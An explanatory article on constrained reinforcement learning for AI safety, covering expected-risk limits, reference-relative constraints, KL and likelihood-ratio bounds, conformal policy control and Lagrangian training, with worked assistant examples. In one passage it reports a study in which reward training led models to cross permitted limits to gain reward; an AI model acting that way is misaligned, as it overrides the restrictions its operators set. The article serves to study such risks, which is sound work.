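# Constrained reinforcement learning with expected risk limits, and what those limits guarantee under adversarial inputs

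## What does a limit on expected risk require?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to earn more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second score, the cost, which measures how unsafe an action was. The aim is to find the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping the average cost below a fixed limit. Applications include robots, self-driving cars and healthcare. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) also describes an emerging use in fine-tuning language models, where the reward usually measures helpfulness and the cost measures harmfulness.

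Because the limit applies to an average, its meaning depends on what goes into that average.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which models a task as a series of steps. At step t, the system is in state s_t and takes action a_t. The environment then moves to state s_{t+1} with probability P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), which depends only on the current state and action. For a robot arm, the state might contain the positions and speeds of the joints, and the action might be the torques that the motors apply. The policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Each step yields a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a). The reward and cost at step t are multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so that later steps count for less and the sum over an endless task stays finite.

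Two numbers then describe a policy, its expected reward and its expected cost:

J_R(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

J_C(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ]

E stands for the mean over everything random in the process. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the problem

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the limit. Researchers call a policy feasible if it meets the limit. The problem still has this form in recent work such as *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026). With several kinds of harm, each can have its own cost function and its own limit d_i, as in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), an early and much-used training method for such problems.

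The standard reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), though *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) also credits Kallenberg (1983) and Ross (1985). Routledge, the publisher, describes Altman's book as covering a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and one chapter is about a single-server queue. AI safety researchers kept the mathematics but changed what the cost represents.

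The cost value V_C(s) is the expected future cost from state s under the policy. A robot arm that has drifted close to a glass has a high cost value even though it hasn't broken anything yet. The average of V_C over the starting states is J_C(π), so the limit J_C(π) ≤ d is equivalent to E[V_C(s_0)] ≤ d, which is how Chen, As and Krause (2025) write it in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*.

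### Probabilities, counts and degrees of harm

If the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the expected cost of a single decision is the probability of a violation. A limit of d = 0.003 then allows three violations per thousand decisions in the long run.

Over a sequence of decisions, the same cost adds up, so without discounting J_C(π) is the expected number of violations per run, which can exceed 1. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, give the example of a self-driving car with an expected number of major accidents below 0.1 per 100 million miles. An expected count differs from the probability that something goes wrong. A count of 0.1 per run could mean one violation in every tenth run or ten violations in every hundredth run. However, the chance of at least one violation is never larger than the expected number of violations. Wachi and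 colleagues describe how researchers use this inequality to replace a limit on the chance of any violation, which is hard to handle directly, with a stricter limit on the expected count.

Costs can also vary in severity, in which case a limit on the expected cost allows more frequent violations if they are less severe. Held and colleagues bound the expected damage from a robot arm by the probability of a safety violation times the maximum damage a violation can cause, which they assume is proportional to the torque the motors may apply. Under a fixed damage limit, an arm running at low torque may therefore violate the safety requirement more often than one running at high torque.

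Some work on language models lets the cost go below zero. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) scores the harmfulness of a response between −C_max and C_max and sets the limit at 0. The mean cost is then no longer a probability, and many very harmless responses can offset a few harmful ones.

However risk is measured, its expected value is an average over three sources of randomness: the starting state, the policy's sampling of actions, and the environment's response to those actions. For an assistant, the starting state is the prompt. Retraining changes how the policy samples actions, but the distributions of starting states and environment responses can change even when the policy does not. A model with fixed weights has a different expected risk on prompts from schoolchildren than on prompts from chemists.

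### A language model as a decision process

The simpler way to fit a language model into this scheme takes the prompt x as the state and the whole response y as a single action. The task ends after one step. Researchers call a one-step problem of this sort a contextual bandit, the term that *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) uses for it. The expected risk becomes

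J_C(π) = E[ c(x, y) ], with x from the prompt distribution D and y from π(· | x).

Nothing happens after the response, so the environment contributes only the prompt.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the other formulation treats each token as an action. The state is the prompt and all the tokens so far. Each action adds its token to the end of the state, so the transition involves no chance. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the final token the score of the whole response and every other token a score of zero. The two formulations then have the same objective, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities and the token scores sum to the response's score. Han and Hu show this for reward, and the same argument covers cost.

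A limit on expected risk requires a discount factor (γ) of 1. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on value estimates for language models, states this value explicitly. With γ = 0.99, a violation that registers at token 500 would count as less than 0.007 of a violation, so a model could lower its measured risk by writing more text before doing harm.

The token view adds a cost value for every partial response, which is the expected cost of the model's possible completions. Chen and colleagues use these values with several costs, each with its own budget, and treat a human label of "safe" on a piece of text as evidence that the cost value at that point is within budget. Transitions become random again when an assistant searches the web or talks with a user over several turns, because the policy doesn't generate the search results or the user's replies.

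### An assistant with two kinds of prompt

Suppose 99% of the prompts an assistant receives are ordinary and 1% are of a rare kind. A response has a risk of 1 if it violates the safety requirement and 0 if it does not. The reference policy is the currently deployed model, against which any new model is compared. It fails on 0.2% of the ordinary prompts and 10% of the rare ones. Assume for simplicity that all prompts of the same kind have the same probability of failure.

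| Kind of prompt | Share of prompts | Probability of failure | Contribution to expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.2% | 0.198% |
| Rare | 1% | 10% | 0.100% |
| All | 100% | | 0.298% |

The expected risk is 0.298%. In a million prompts, the assistant fails about 2,980 times, and about 1,000 of those failures occur on the 10,000 rare prompts. Someone who sends 100 independent prompts from this mix can expect 0.298 failures, so the chance of at least one failure is at most 29.8%. The actual chance is about 26%.

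### Four things that "safe" can mean

Whether this assistant is safe depends on which safety requirement is meant. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) begins with a list of safety objectives that range from no violation at all to no violation in expectation. For a system that takes inputs from the public, four requirements need to be distinguished.

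The limit may require the system's mean cost over all cases to be at most d. When d = 0.3%, the reference policy barely meets this requirement.

A policy may have to meet a chance constraint, which allows only a stated share of cases to have a cost above some threshold. If each prompt is a case and its cost is the probability of failure, the reference policy satisfies the rule that at most 2% of prompts may have a failure probability above 1%, because only the rare prompts exceed 1%. It would still satisfy that rule if it failed on the rare prompts every time, although its expected risk would then be about 1.2%.

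A stricter requirement is that violations have probability zero over prompts from the distribution and responses from the policy. The reference policy fails this requirement, as does any other policy with a positive probability of violation, however small.

Finally, the system's risk may have to stay within the limit for every input in a stated set, including inputs that the prompt distribution never produces. This is the only one of the four requirements that covers new prompts an attacker might invent later. If the set contains only the two kinds of prompt in the table, the worst-case risk is 10%, more than thirty times the average.

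The standard CMDP limits cost only on average, so individual runs can exceed the limit, as a toy problem from Jiang and colleagues shows. There are three routes to a goal. Two of them earn a reward of 8 at a cost of 5, the third earns 3 at a cost of 3, and the limit is 4. If no run may exceed the limit, only the third route is allowed and the reward is 3. If only the mean cost has to stay within the limit, the best policy takes one of the first two routes half of the time and the third route otherwise. Its mean reward is 5.5 and its mean cost is exactly 4, but on average half of its runs exceed the limit. Optimal policies for constrained problems often have to choose at random like this, whereas an unconstrained Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness.

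### Why researchers settled on the average

The main mathematical reason is linearity. Define the state-action frequency ν(s, a) as the discounted number of times that the policy is expected to visit state s and take action a there:

ν(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

Both expected scores are then plain weighted sums, J_R(π) = Σ ν(s, a) r(s, a) and J_C(π) = Σ ν(s, a) c(s, a). The frequencies have to be non-negative and consistent with the environment. With μ(s′) for the probability of starting in state s′, that means

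Σ_a ν(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) ν(s, a) for every state s′.

In words, the visits to a state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. The whole problem is linear in ν, so it is a linear programme, which standard software solves reliably. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits this result to Altman. Once the best frequencies are known, the policy is π(a | s) = ν(s, a) / Σ_a′ ν(s, a′), as *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains. The last column of the assistant's table is a small example of the same weighted sum, with each kind of prompt weighted by its share.

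Nobody solves this linear programme for a language model, because the model's states cannot be listed. The additive structure still helps, because the expected value of reward plus a weighted cost equals the expected reward plus the weighted expected cost. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can therefore work on the combined score. Wachi and colleagues give the constraint's similarity to the reward as one reason the formulation is popular. Of the 47 algorithms in their table, 23 address a limit on expected cumulative cost, and the rest address six alternatives.

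Du and colleagues start from the requirement that every response a language model can sample has a cost of at most 0. Because they considered this too hard to solve with neural networks, they limit the expected cost instead, as several groups had done before them. Ordinary sampling makes the strict requirement even harder to meet, because a language model normally gives every token, and therefore every harmful response, a probability above zero.

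A limit on expected frequencies applies to all states together, so what a policy may do in one state depends on how much risk it runs in the others. In the assistant's case, a 10% failure rate on rare prompts fits under a limit of 0.3% only because ordinary prompts are so common and rarely go wrong. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that the only optimal policy of such a problem can violate Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from any state the plan has reached. Limits that each individual run must satisfy do not have this drawback.

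Averages are also easy to estimate. Han and Hu point out that the prompt distribution is unknown and there are too many possible responses to enumerate, so in practice an average over sampled responses replaces the exact mean. In the experiments of *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each round of training draws a batch of prompts uniformly from a dataset and estimates the expected reward and cost from two separate models' scores of the responses. The risk limit therefore applies to an average over that dataset, which may not resemble the prompts of real users.

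Estimating the assistant's expected risk doesn't require knowing that the rare kind of prompt exists. A random sample of 10,000 prompts gives an estimate of 0.298%, with a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points. Estimating the 10% failure rate on the rare kind from the same sample requires sorting the prompts by kind, and the result is less precise. Only about 100 of the prompts are of the rare kind, and about 10 of those lead to a failure, so the standard error is about 3 percentage points.

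## How is the limit set relative to a reference policy?

A limit such as d = 0.3% needs a justification, and for many systems no accepted figure exists. A developer who already runs a system can instead require that its replacement be no riskier, or only slightly riskier. The relative constraint expresses this as

J_C(π) ≤ J_C(π_ref) + ε,

where π_ref is the reference policy and ε is the additional risk that the developer will tolerate. With ε = 0, the new policy must be at least as safe as the reference on average. A negative ε demands an improvement.

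### Relative and fixed limits

Once the developer has measured J_C(π_ref), the relative constraint is an ordinary CMDP limit with d = J_C(π_ref) + ε. A fixed limit only makes sense if the measured cost is accurate in absolute terms. If an automatic classifier detects only half of all violations, for example, a measured risk of 0.3% corresponds to a true risk of 0.6%, and a policy can break a limit of 0.3% without anyone noticing. This error doesn't affect the relative constraint with ε = 0, because the classifier halves the measured risk of both policies. An error that differs between the policies does affect it, for example if the new model's harmful answers are worded in ways that the classifier tends to miss.

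The drawback is that the new policy may repeat the reference's faults. The assistant from the previous section fails on 10% of the rare prompts, and a successor with the same failure rates satisfies the relative constraint with ε = 0, even if 10% is unacceptable.

Risk can also accumulate over repeated updates if each release becomes the reference for the next, because the tolerance applies again each time. With ε = 0.05 percentage points, ten releases could raise the assistant's expected risk from 0.298% to 0.798% without any release breaking the rule. Comparing every release with the original reference prevents this, as does adding a fixed limit.

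### Harm counted case by case

The relative constraint compares two means, so improvements in some cases can offset deterioration in others. Suppose a new assistant fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 19.9% of rare ones. Its expected risk is 0.099% + 0.199% = 0.298%, the same as before, but people who send rare prompts see about twice as many failures.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count harm for each individual instead. In their introductory example, four patients each receive either surgery or medication at two points in time. Giving everyone surgery both times produces the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the eight decisions the patient would have done better with medication. Giving surgery only at the first point lowers the total to 29 and the share of harmful decisions to a quarter.

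Their harm rate for action a, compared with a reference action a′ in state x, is

HR(x; a, a′) = Pr( Y(a) < Y(a′) | X = x ),

where Y(a) is the outcome the individual would have under action a, and higher outcomes are better. The policy-relative harm rate uses the same formula with the actions that the new policy and the reference policy choose in state x.

This is much harder to measure than a difference of means, because a patient who has surgery doesn't reveal what medication would have done. Data on both treatments show the distribution of outcomes under each, but they don't show how the two outcomes go together in one person. For normally distributed outcomes with means r and standard deviations σ, the harm rate is

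Φ( (r(x, a′) − r(x, a)) / √(σ_a² + σ_a′² − 2ρσ_aσ_a′) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the two potential outcomes. Suppose surgery is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 2. The harm rate is then 36% if ρ = 0 and 13% if ρ = 0.9. No amount of such data can settle which is right, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for ρ.

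They tested the idea on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with one fixed treatment as the reference and a penalty for each action's estimated harm rate. A policy trained without the penalty had an estimated outcome of 6.063 and a harm rate of 0.268. With ρ = 0, the largest penalty lowered the harm rate by about three quarters, to 0.065, and the outcome by about 16%, to 5.095. With ρ = 1, the outcome was 5.066 and the harm rate 0.077. However, they report a harm rate of 0.268 for the unpenalised policy at every ρ, although the formula makes that rate depend on ρ, so their results show little about how much the measured harm depends on the assumed correlation.

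Language models are easier to study in this respect because a developer can send the same prompt to both models, but random sampling still complicates the comparison. If the deployed assistant answers every prompt twice, independently, the first answer will succeed and the second will fail on about 0.288% of prompts. A case-by-case count would record these as harms, even though the model is being compared with itself. A developer can avoid this artefact by sampling each prompt many times and comparing the two models' failure probabilities. The developer can then use a chance constraint to limit the share of prompts on which the failure probability rises.

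### Staying close to the reference

Many training methods for language models keep the new policy near the reference by penalising the KL divergence between them. For a prompt x, this is

KL = Σ_y π(y | x) ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

and the usual penalty averages it over prompts. Staying close in this sense is a different requirement from being as safe as the reference.

A model can move far from the reference policy without becoming riskier. One that refuses every request, or gives the same answers in another language, has a very large KL divergence from the reference. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) describes a less obvious case in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The total KL divergence is the divergence of the reasoning plus that of the answer given the reasoning, so a change in the reasoning text can make the total large even if the model gets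 from reasoning to answer in nearly the same way. In the paper's measurements on 1.5-billion-parameter models, training for reasoning moved the models much further from their starting points than ordinary instruction tuning did.

A model can also become riskier while staying close. How much riskier follows from a short derivation. For one prompt, the change in risk is

risk(π) − risk(π_ref) = Σ_y ( π(y | x) − π_ref(y | x) ) c(x, y).

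If costs lie between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the cost is 1 for every response that gained probability and 0 for every response that lost it. The sum then equals the total amount of probability that moved, known as the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that this distance is at most √(KL/2). The same argument covers a fall in risk, so

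|risk(π) − risk(π_ref)| ≤ √(KL/2).

The bound also holds for expected risk when the KL is averaged over prompts, because the average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average.

With an average KL of 0.02, the bound on the rise in expected risk is √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. The assistant's expected risk is 0.298%, so the bound allows it to rise to 10.298%. To guarantee a rise of at most 0.1 percentage points, the KL would have to be 0.000002, which leaves almost no room for learning.

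Pinsker's inequality gives a loose bound when the reference's risk is small. For the assistant, the exact maximum risk under an average KL of 0.02 is about 1.9%, more than six times the original risk. A limit on average KL also allows large changes on rare prompts. If a model leaves its answers to ordinary prompts unchanged, it can have a KL of 2 on each rare prompt, because rare prompts make up only 1% of the total. That is enough to raise the failure rate on them from 10% to about 95%.

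### Training on a reward unrelated to safety

The KL bound allows for the worst case, in which the responses that gain probability are the harmful ones. Assumptions about the reward can give a tighter bound. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), an Amazon study, examines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the model's answer to a maths or coding problem is correct.

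Their analysis assumes that each response follows one of finitely many "token paths", and that the path r fixes both the probability of a correct answer, g(r), and the probability of a safe one, s(r). Training can change how often the model takes each path, but not how safe the path is. They also assume that training reaches the exact optimum of reward minus β times the KL divergence, at which each path's reference probability is multiplied by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β) and rescaled. The change in the probability of a safe response is then

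|Cov_ref(s, w)| / E_ref[w].

The covariance measures whether the paths that gain probability are safer or less safe than the others. If success and safety are statistically independent under the reference policy, the covariance and the change in safety are both zero.

Without independence, Cho and colleagues use a worst-case bound of √χ², where χ² is another measure of divergence, the mean squared likelihood ratio minus 1. This is weaker than the bound derived above, because KL never exceeds χ². If half of the reference's paths to a problem always succeed, the other half always fail, and training removes the failing half, the χ² bound allows a change of 100 percentage points, which is no restriction, while √(KL/2) allows 59. Their settings for β, 0.001 for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.0001 for a 7-billion-parameter one, are so small that the exact optimum would remove failing paths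 almost entirely. The theoretical case for unchanged safety therefore depends on independence rather than on the KL penalty.

The theory also doesn't cover the prompts that matter most for safety. The objective averages over training prompts, here maths and code, so it doesn't determine how the policy answers any others. How training on maths changes the policy's answer to a request for dangerous advice depends on how the network generalises, which has to be measured.

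Cho and colleagues used five sets of harmful prompts, 1,418 prompts in total, to test models before and after training. Across all models trained with verifiable rewards, the rate of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1). Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, raised it by about 25 points. The table gives the rates on the largest set, I-BeaverTails, which has 1,000 prompts.

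| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verifiable rewards, maths | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifiable rewards, maths (GRPO algorithm) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifiable rewards, maths (REINFORCE++ algorithm) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifiable rewards, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifiable rewards, maths | 14.3% | 17.1% |
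| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Verifiable rewards, maths | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The advantage over supervised fine-tuning is large, but the evidence that safety stays the same is weaker. On this set, four of the six models trained with verifiable rewards became more harmful. The average harmful rate fell only because of the two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to most of the prompts before training. The 32-billion-parameter model was the safest at the start, but its harmful rate rose by 5.8 points, with standard errors of about 1 point on each measurement, so it fails a relative constraint with ε = 0 on this set.

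Independence clearly fails when breaking a rule helps to earn the reward. The tasks in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) limit what the model is permitted to do, and crossing those limits can increase the reward. The base model completed the task safely under restricted permission in 72.9% of attempts. This figure was 25.0% after training on the task reward alone, and 91.7% after training with an added penalty for violations.

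### A cap on the likelihood ratio

A stronger form of closeness does limit risk prompt by prompt. Suppose the new policy never makes any response more than b times as probable as the reference does, so that π(y | x) ≤ b π_ref(y | x) for every response y. As long as costs are never negative,

risk(π at x) = Σ_y π(y | x) c(x, y) ≤ b Σ_y π_ref(y | x) c(x, y) = b × risk(π_ref at x).

With b = 2, the assistant's failure rate can rise to at most 0.4% on ordinary prompts and 20% on rare ones, so its expected risk is at most 0.596%. A ratio of at most 2 also limits the KL to ln 2, about 0.69, but Pinsker's inequality applied to that figure alone would only limit the rise in risk to 59 percentage points. The cap on the ratio gives a much tighter bound because responses that the reference almost never produces must stay rare.

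The next table compares what the different conditions permit for the assistant. Each figure is the highest possible value under that condition alone.

| Condition on the new policy | Expected risk | Failure rate on rare prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Relative constraint with ε = 0 | 0.298% | 29.8% |
| Average KL of 0.02 | about 1.9% | about 95% |
| Likelihood ratio of at most 2 | 0.596% | 20% |

The relative constraint limits average risk most strictly, but the ratio cap is the strictest on rare prompts. The ratio bound holds on every prompt where the cap holds, including prompts no one has thought of. It only helps where the reference is safe, however. If an attacker finds a prompt on which the reference fails half the time, a cap of 2 lets the new policy fail every time.

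The cap also has to apply to whole responses. If it limits only each token's ratio to 1.01, the ratio for a 500-token response can still reach about 145. The inequality may not hold for costs that can be negative, such as the harmfulness scores of Du and colleagues, because the new policy could raise the mean cost by producing fewer of the responses with negative scores.

### Conformal policy control

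Developers usually have a tolerable level of risk in mind, not a tolerable likelihood ratio. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for converting a risk limit into a limit on the likelihood ratio. The user supplies a limit d on the expected cost, a reference policy that already meets it, and a new policy trained for reward by any method. The method then constructs a policy between the two that is as close to the new one as the data on the reference policy can justify.

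The data come from running the reference policy and recording its actions and their costs. Part of this record can be used for training, and the rest is the calibration data. This makes it possible to assess the new policy's risk without deploying it.

For each candidate threshold b, the method defines a capped policy

π_b(y | x) = min( π(y | x), b π_ref(y | x) ) / ψ(b),

where ψ(b) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. A very small b gives back the reference policy and a very large b gives the new policy.

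The method then estimates the risk of each capped policy by reweighting the calibration data. A response that the capped policy gives three times as often as the reference counts three times, in accordance with the identity

E_π[c] = E_ref[ (π / π_ref) c ].

This works because the developer knows the exact probability that each of the two policies gives to an action, even without knowing what effects the action will have. After several rounds of updating, the calibration data come from a series of earlier policies, and the developer computes the weights by comparing the capped policy with a mixture of them.

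To allow for the next, unseen case, the method adds an imaginary one with the maximum possible cost B and the largest weight that any case is likely to have. The estimate is

R(b) = Σ_i w_i c_i + w_max B,

with all the weights scaled to sum to 1. The imaginary case matters a great deal when d is small. Even if all weights are equal and the calibration data contain no violation, a limit of 0.3% requires at least 333 calibration cases, because the imaginary violation alone contributes 1/(n + 1). The assistant's reference policy has a risk of 0.298%, so it would need about 50,000 cases for its own average estimate to fit under the limit.

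If a developer chooses the threshold b by estimating the risk of many candidates and picking the most aggressive one that looks safe, the developer tends to pick one whose risk is underestimated by chance. Prinster and colleagues instead test thresholds from smallest to largest and stop as soon as R(b) exceeds d. They use the last threshold that passed, so every smaller threshold has passed as well. If even the smallest one fails, the system keeps the reference policy.

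At deployment, the system uses rejection sampling to produce responses from the capped policy. It draws a response from the new policy, accepts it with probability min(1, b π_ref / π), and repeats until it accepts one, which takes 1/ψ(b) attempts on average. When b is small, it is more efficient to draw from the reference policy and accept with probability min(1, π / (b π_ref)).

Because the rescaling divides by ψ(b), the capped policy's likelihood ratio can reach b/ψ(b), which is larger than b whenever ψ(b) is below 1. Suppose a rare prompt has only one harmful answer and one harmless one, and the harmful answer has probability 0.1 under the reference and 0.6 under the new policy. With b = 2, the cap reduces the harmful answer's probability to 0.2 and leaves the harmless answer at 0.4. These sum to 0.6, so after rescaling the harmful answer has a probability of one third. That is about 3.33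 times its probability under the reference, and more than the 0.2 that a ratio of 2 would allow. The risk estimate is unaffected because its weights use the rescaled probabilities.

### What conformal policy control guarantees

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected cost is at most

d + max(d, B − d) × ε_s,

where ε_s measures how much the chosen threshold changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case replaces another. The second term can be larger than the limit. With B = 1, d = 0.3% and an ε_s of 0.01, it adds about 1 percentage point. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which involve a sum over all orderings of the data and are too expensive to compute. The implementation uses approximations, including an estimate of the largest weight from a sample, so whether the limit holds in practice is partly an empirical question.

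The paper's three main experiments address it in quite different settings. One, on medical question answering, tests a related method for choosing a threshold, not the control of a policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered the questions, another model split the answers into separate claims, and the method removed claims below a chosen confidence level. The limit applied to the share of the remaining claims that were false. Over 25 random splits of the data, this share stayed at or below the target for all 20 targets between 0.5% and 10%, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

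One experiment tested policy control on a learner that chose which data points to label next. It used three datasets, on robot arm movement, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. The researchers marked some records as off-limits, and the learner started with 48 records and made 10 further choices. The violation rate stayed at the target of 20%, and in some cases the controlled learner predicted more accurately than the uncontrolled one.

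In the remaining experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a simplified protein design task, where some sequences are infeasible. Without control, more than 80% of the proposals became infeasible. The method kept the rate near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% slightly improved the final results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. These experiments are useful demonstrations, but rates of 20% or 60% are far above the 0.3% relevant to the assistant, where violations are rare and a few heavily weighted cases can dominate the estimate.

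The guarantee is still on expected cost, averaged over prompts and over the random draw of calibration data. Prinster and colleagues note that it is less informative about whether a particular action is safe in a particular context. It also assumes the distribution of prompts stays the same. Reweighting corrects for the change in the policy, which the developer controls, but not for a change in what users send.

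### Why online methods want a strictly safe baseline

Conformal policy control requires a reference policy that meets the limit. Methods that learn online, while the system is in use, often make the stronger assumption that they start from a baseline policy whose cost c_0 is known and strictly below the limit d. The difference d − c_0 is a budget for trying policies of unknown risk.

Suppose the learner can only say that a new policy's cost is at most u. It can follow the new policy in a randomly chosen share θ of runs and the baseline in the rest. The expected cost stays within the limit if

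θu + (1 − θ)c_0 ≤ d, which means θ ≤ (d − c_0) / (u − c_0).

With a baseline risk of 0.1%, a limit of 0.3% and no information about the new policy (u = 100%), the learner can use the new policy on about 0.2% of prompts. Once the learner has enough data to bound the new policy's risk at 1%, that share rises to about 22%. The limit therefore holds from the start, whereas a learner without a safe baseline may have to break it to find out which policies are safe.

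The learner can try unknown policies only if the reference policy's risk is below the limit. The assistant's reference has a risk of 0.298%, so under a limit of 0.3% the learner could try an unknown policy on only about one prompt in 50,000. The reference policy's risk, c_0, has to be known in advance. Otherwise the learner would have to estimate how much it can explore while already exploring, and an estimate of c_0 that is too low would lead it to explore too much.

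## How does training enforce the limit?

A neural network learns through many small steps that each improve a single number. Most training methods therefore turn the limit into a penalty by subtracting λ times the cost from the reward. They adjust λ, the Lagrange multiplier, until the policy stays within the limit.

### From a limit to a price

The Lagrangian combines the expected reward J_R(π) with the limit J_C(π) ≤ d:

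L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ ( J_C(π) − d ), with λ ≥ 0.

If a policy exceeds the limit, L falls without bound as λ grows. If it is within the limit, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals J_R(π). The policy that maximizes the minimum of L over λ is therefore the best feasible policy, so the constrained problem is the same as max_π min_λ L(π, λ).

Training works with the opposite order. The dual function is

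D(λ) = max_π L(π, λ).

With λ fixed, finding this maximum is ordinary reinforcement learning on the combined score r − λc, because λd is a constant. D(λ) is never below the best feasible reward, since a feasible policy pays no net penalty. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this upper bound as low as possible. The slope of D is d − J_C(π), measured at the best policy for the current λ, so the bound falls if λ rises while the cost is over the limit. This suggests two alternating updates:

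1. Improve the policy on J_R(π) − λJ_C(π), keeping λ fixed.
2. Replace λ by max( 0, λ + α( J_C(π) − d ) ), where α is a step size.

When violations are rare, the second update can be very slow. If an assistant's risk is 0.5% and the limit is 0.3%, a step size of 0.01 adds only 0.00002 to λ per update, so λ needs 50,000 updates to rise by 1. Developers have to use a larger step size or a different cost scale.

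PPO-Lagrangian applies this scheme to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO uses the advantage A_R(s, a), which is how much more reward the policy can expect after taking action a in state s than it can expect from that state on average. A second critic provides the cost advantage A_C(s, a) in the same way, and the policy trains on

A = A_R − λA_C.

An action with A_R = 0.5 and A_C = 0.2 has a combined advantage of 0.3 when λ = 1, so training makes the action more likely. When λ = 3, the combined advantage is −0.1, so training makes the action less likely.

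PPO then maximises the mean of min(ρA, clip(ρ)A), where ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability before the update, and clip(ρ) keeps this ratio within a narrow range such as 0.9 to 1.1. Taking the minimum gives a cautious estimate of the improvement. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives a version that clips the reward and cost terms separately and takes the minimum of each. For a cost, the minimum is optimistic, so combining the advantages before clipping is safer. *Safe RLHF* also divides the loss by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier doesn't cause very large steps.

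### When the dual problem has no gap

The lowest value of D could be higher than the best feasible reward, in which case minimizing D would not solve the constrained problem. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the two are equal if the rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition).

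The result isn't obvious, because J_R and J_C are not concave or convex functions of the policy's action probabilities. The proof uses the state-action frequencies from the first section. For any weighted average of two policies' frequencies, there is a third policy with exactly those frequencies, so its expected reward and cost are the same weighted average of theirs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limit d. The optimal multiplier is the slope of this function, which is the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the limit is loosened.

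The theorem covers all possible policies, but a network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that the loss is small if the network can come close to any policy, but small errors can accumulate over a long task. With γ = 0.99, a network that matches the action probabilities in every state to within 0.001 is only guaranteed to match the normalised frequencies to within 0.1. The theorem also assumes that someone can find the best policy for each λ, but training does not guarantee this.

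### Why the final policy can break the limit

The right Lagrange multiplier doesn't always identify the right policy, so constrained reinforcement learning can be harder than the absence of a duality gap suggests. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that, without a gap, finding the multiplier appears to be the only difficulty added to ordinary reinforcement learning.

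In the toy problem of Jiang and colleagues, two routes earn a reward of 8 at a cost of 5, a third earns 3 at a cost of 3, and the cost limit is 4. The Lagrangian is 8 − λ for the higher-cost routes and 3 + λ for the lower-cost one. These are equal at λ = 2.5, where the dual function D is 5.5, the best feasible reward. There is therefore no duality gap, but the best response is a higher-cost route when λ is below 2.5 and the lower-cost route when λ is above it.

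Suppose λ starts at 2 and the step size is 1. The policy takes the higher-cost route, so λ rises to 3. It then takes the lower-cost route, so λ falls back to 2, and the cycle repeats. Over many updates, the average cost is 4 and the average reward is 5.5, which is optimal. But the final policy either exceeds the limit by 1 or earns a reward of only 3. A smaller step size reduces the swings in λ, but the policy still alternates between the two routes.

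The guarantee for the average comes from the multiplier's own history. Each update raises λ by at least α( J_C(π_k) − d ), where π_k is the policy at update k. Adding up T updates gives

average of J_C(π_k) − d ≤ (λ_T − λ_0) / (αT).

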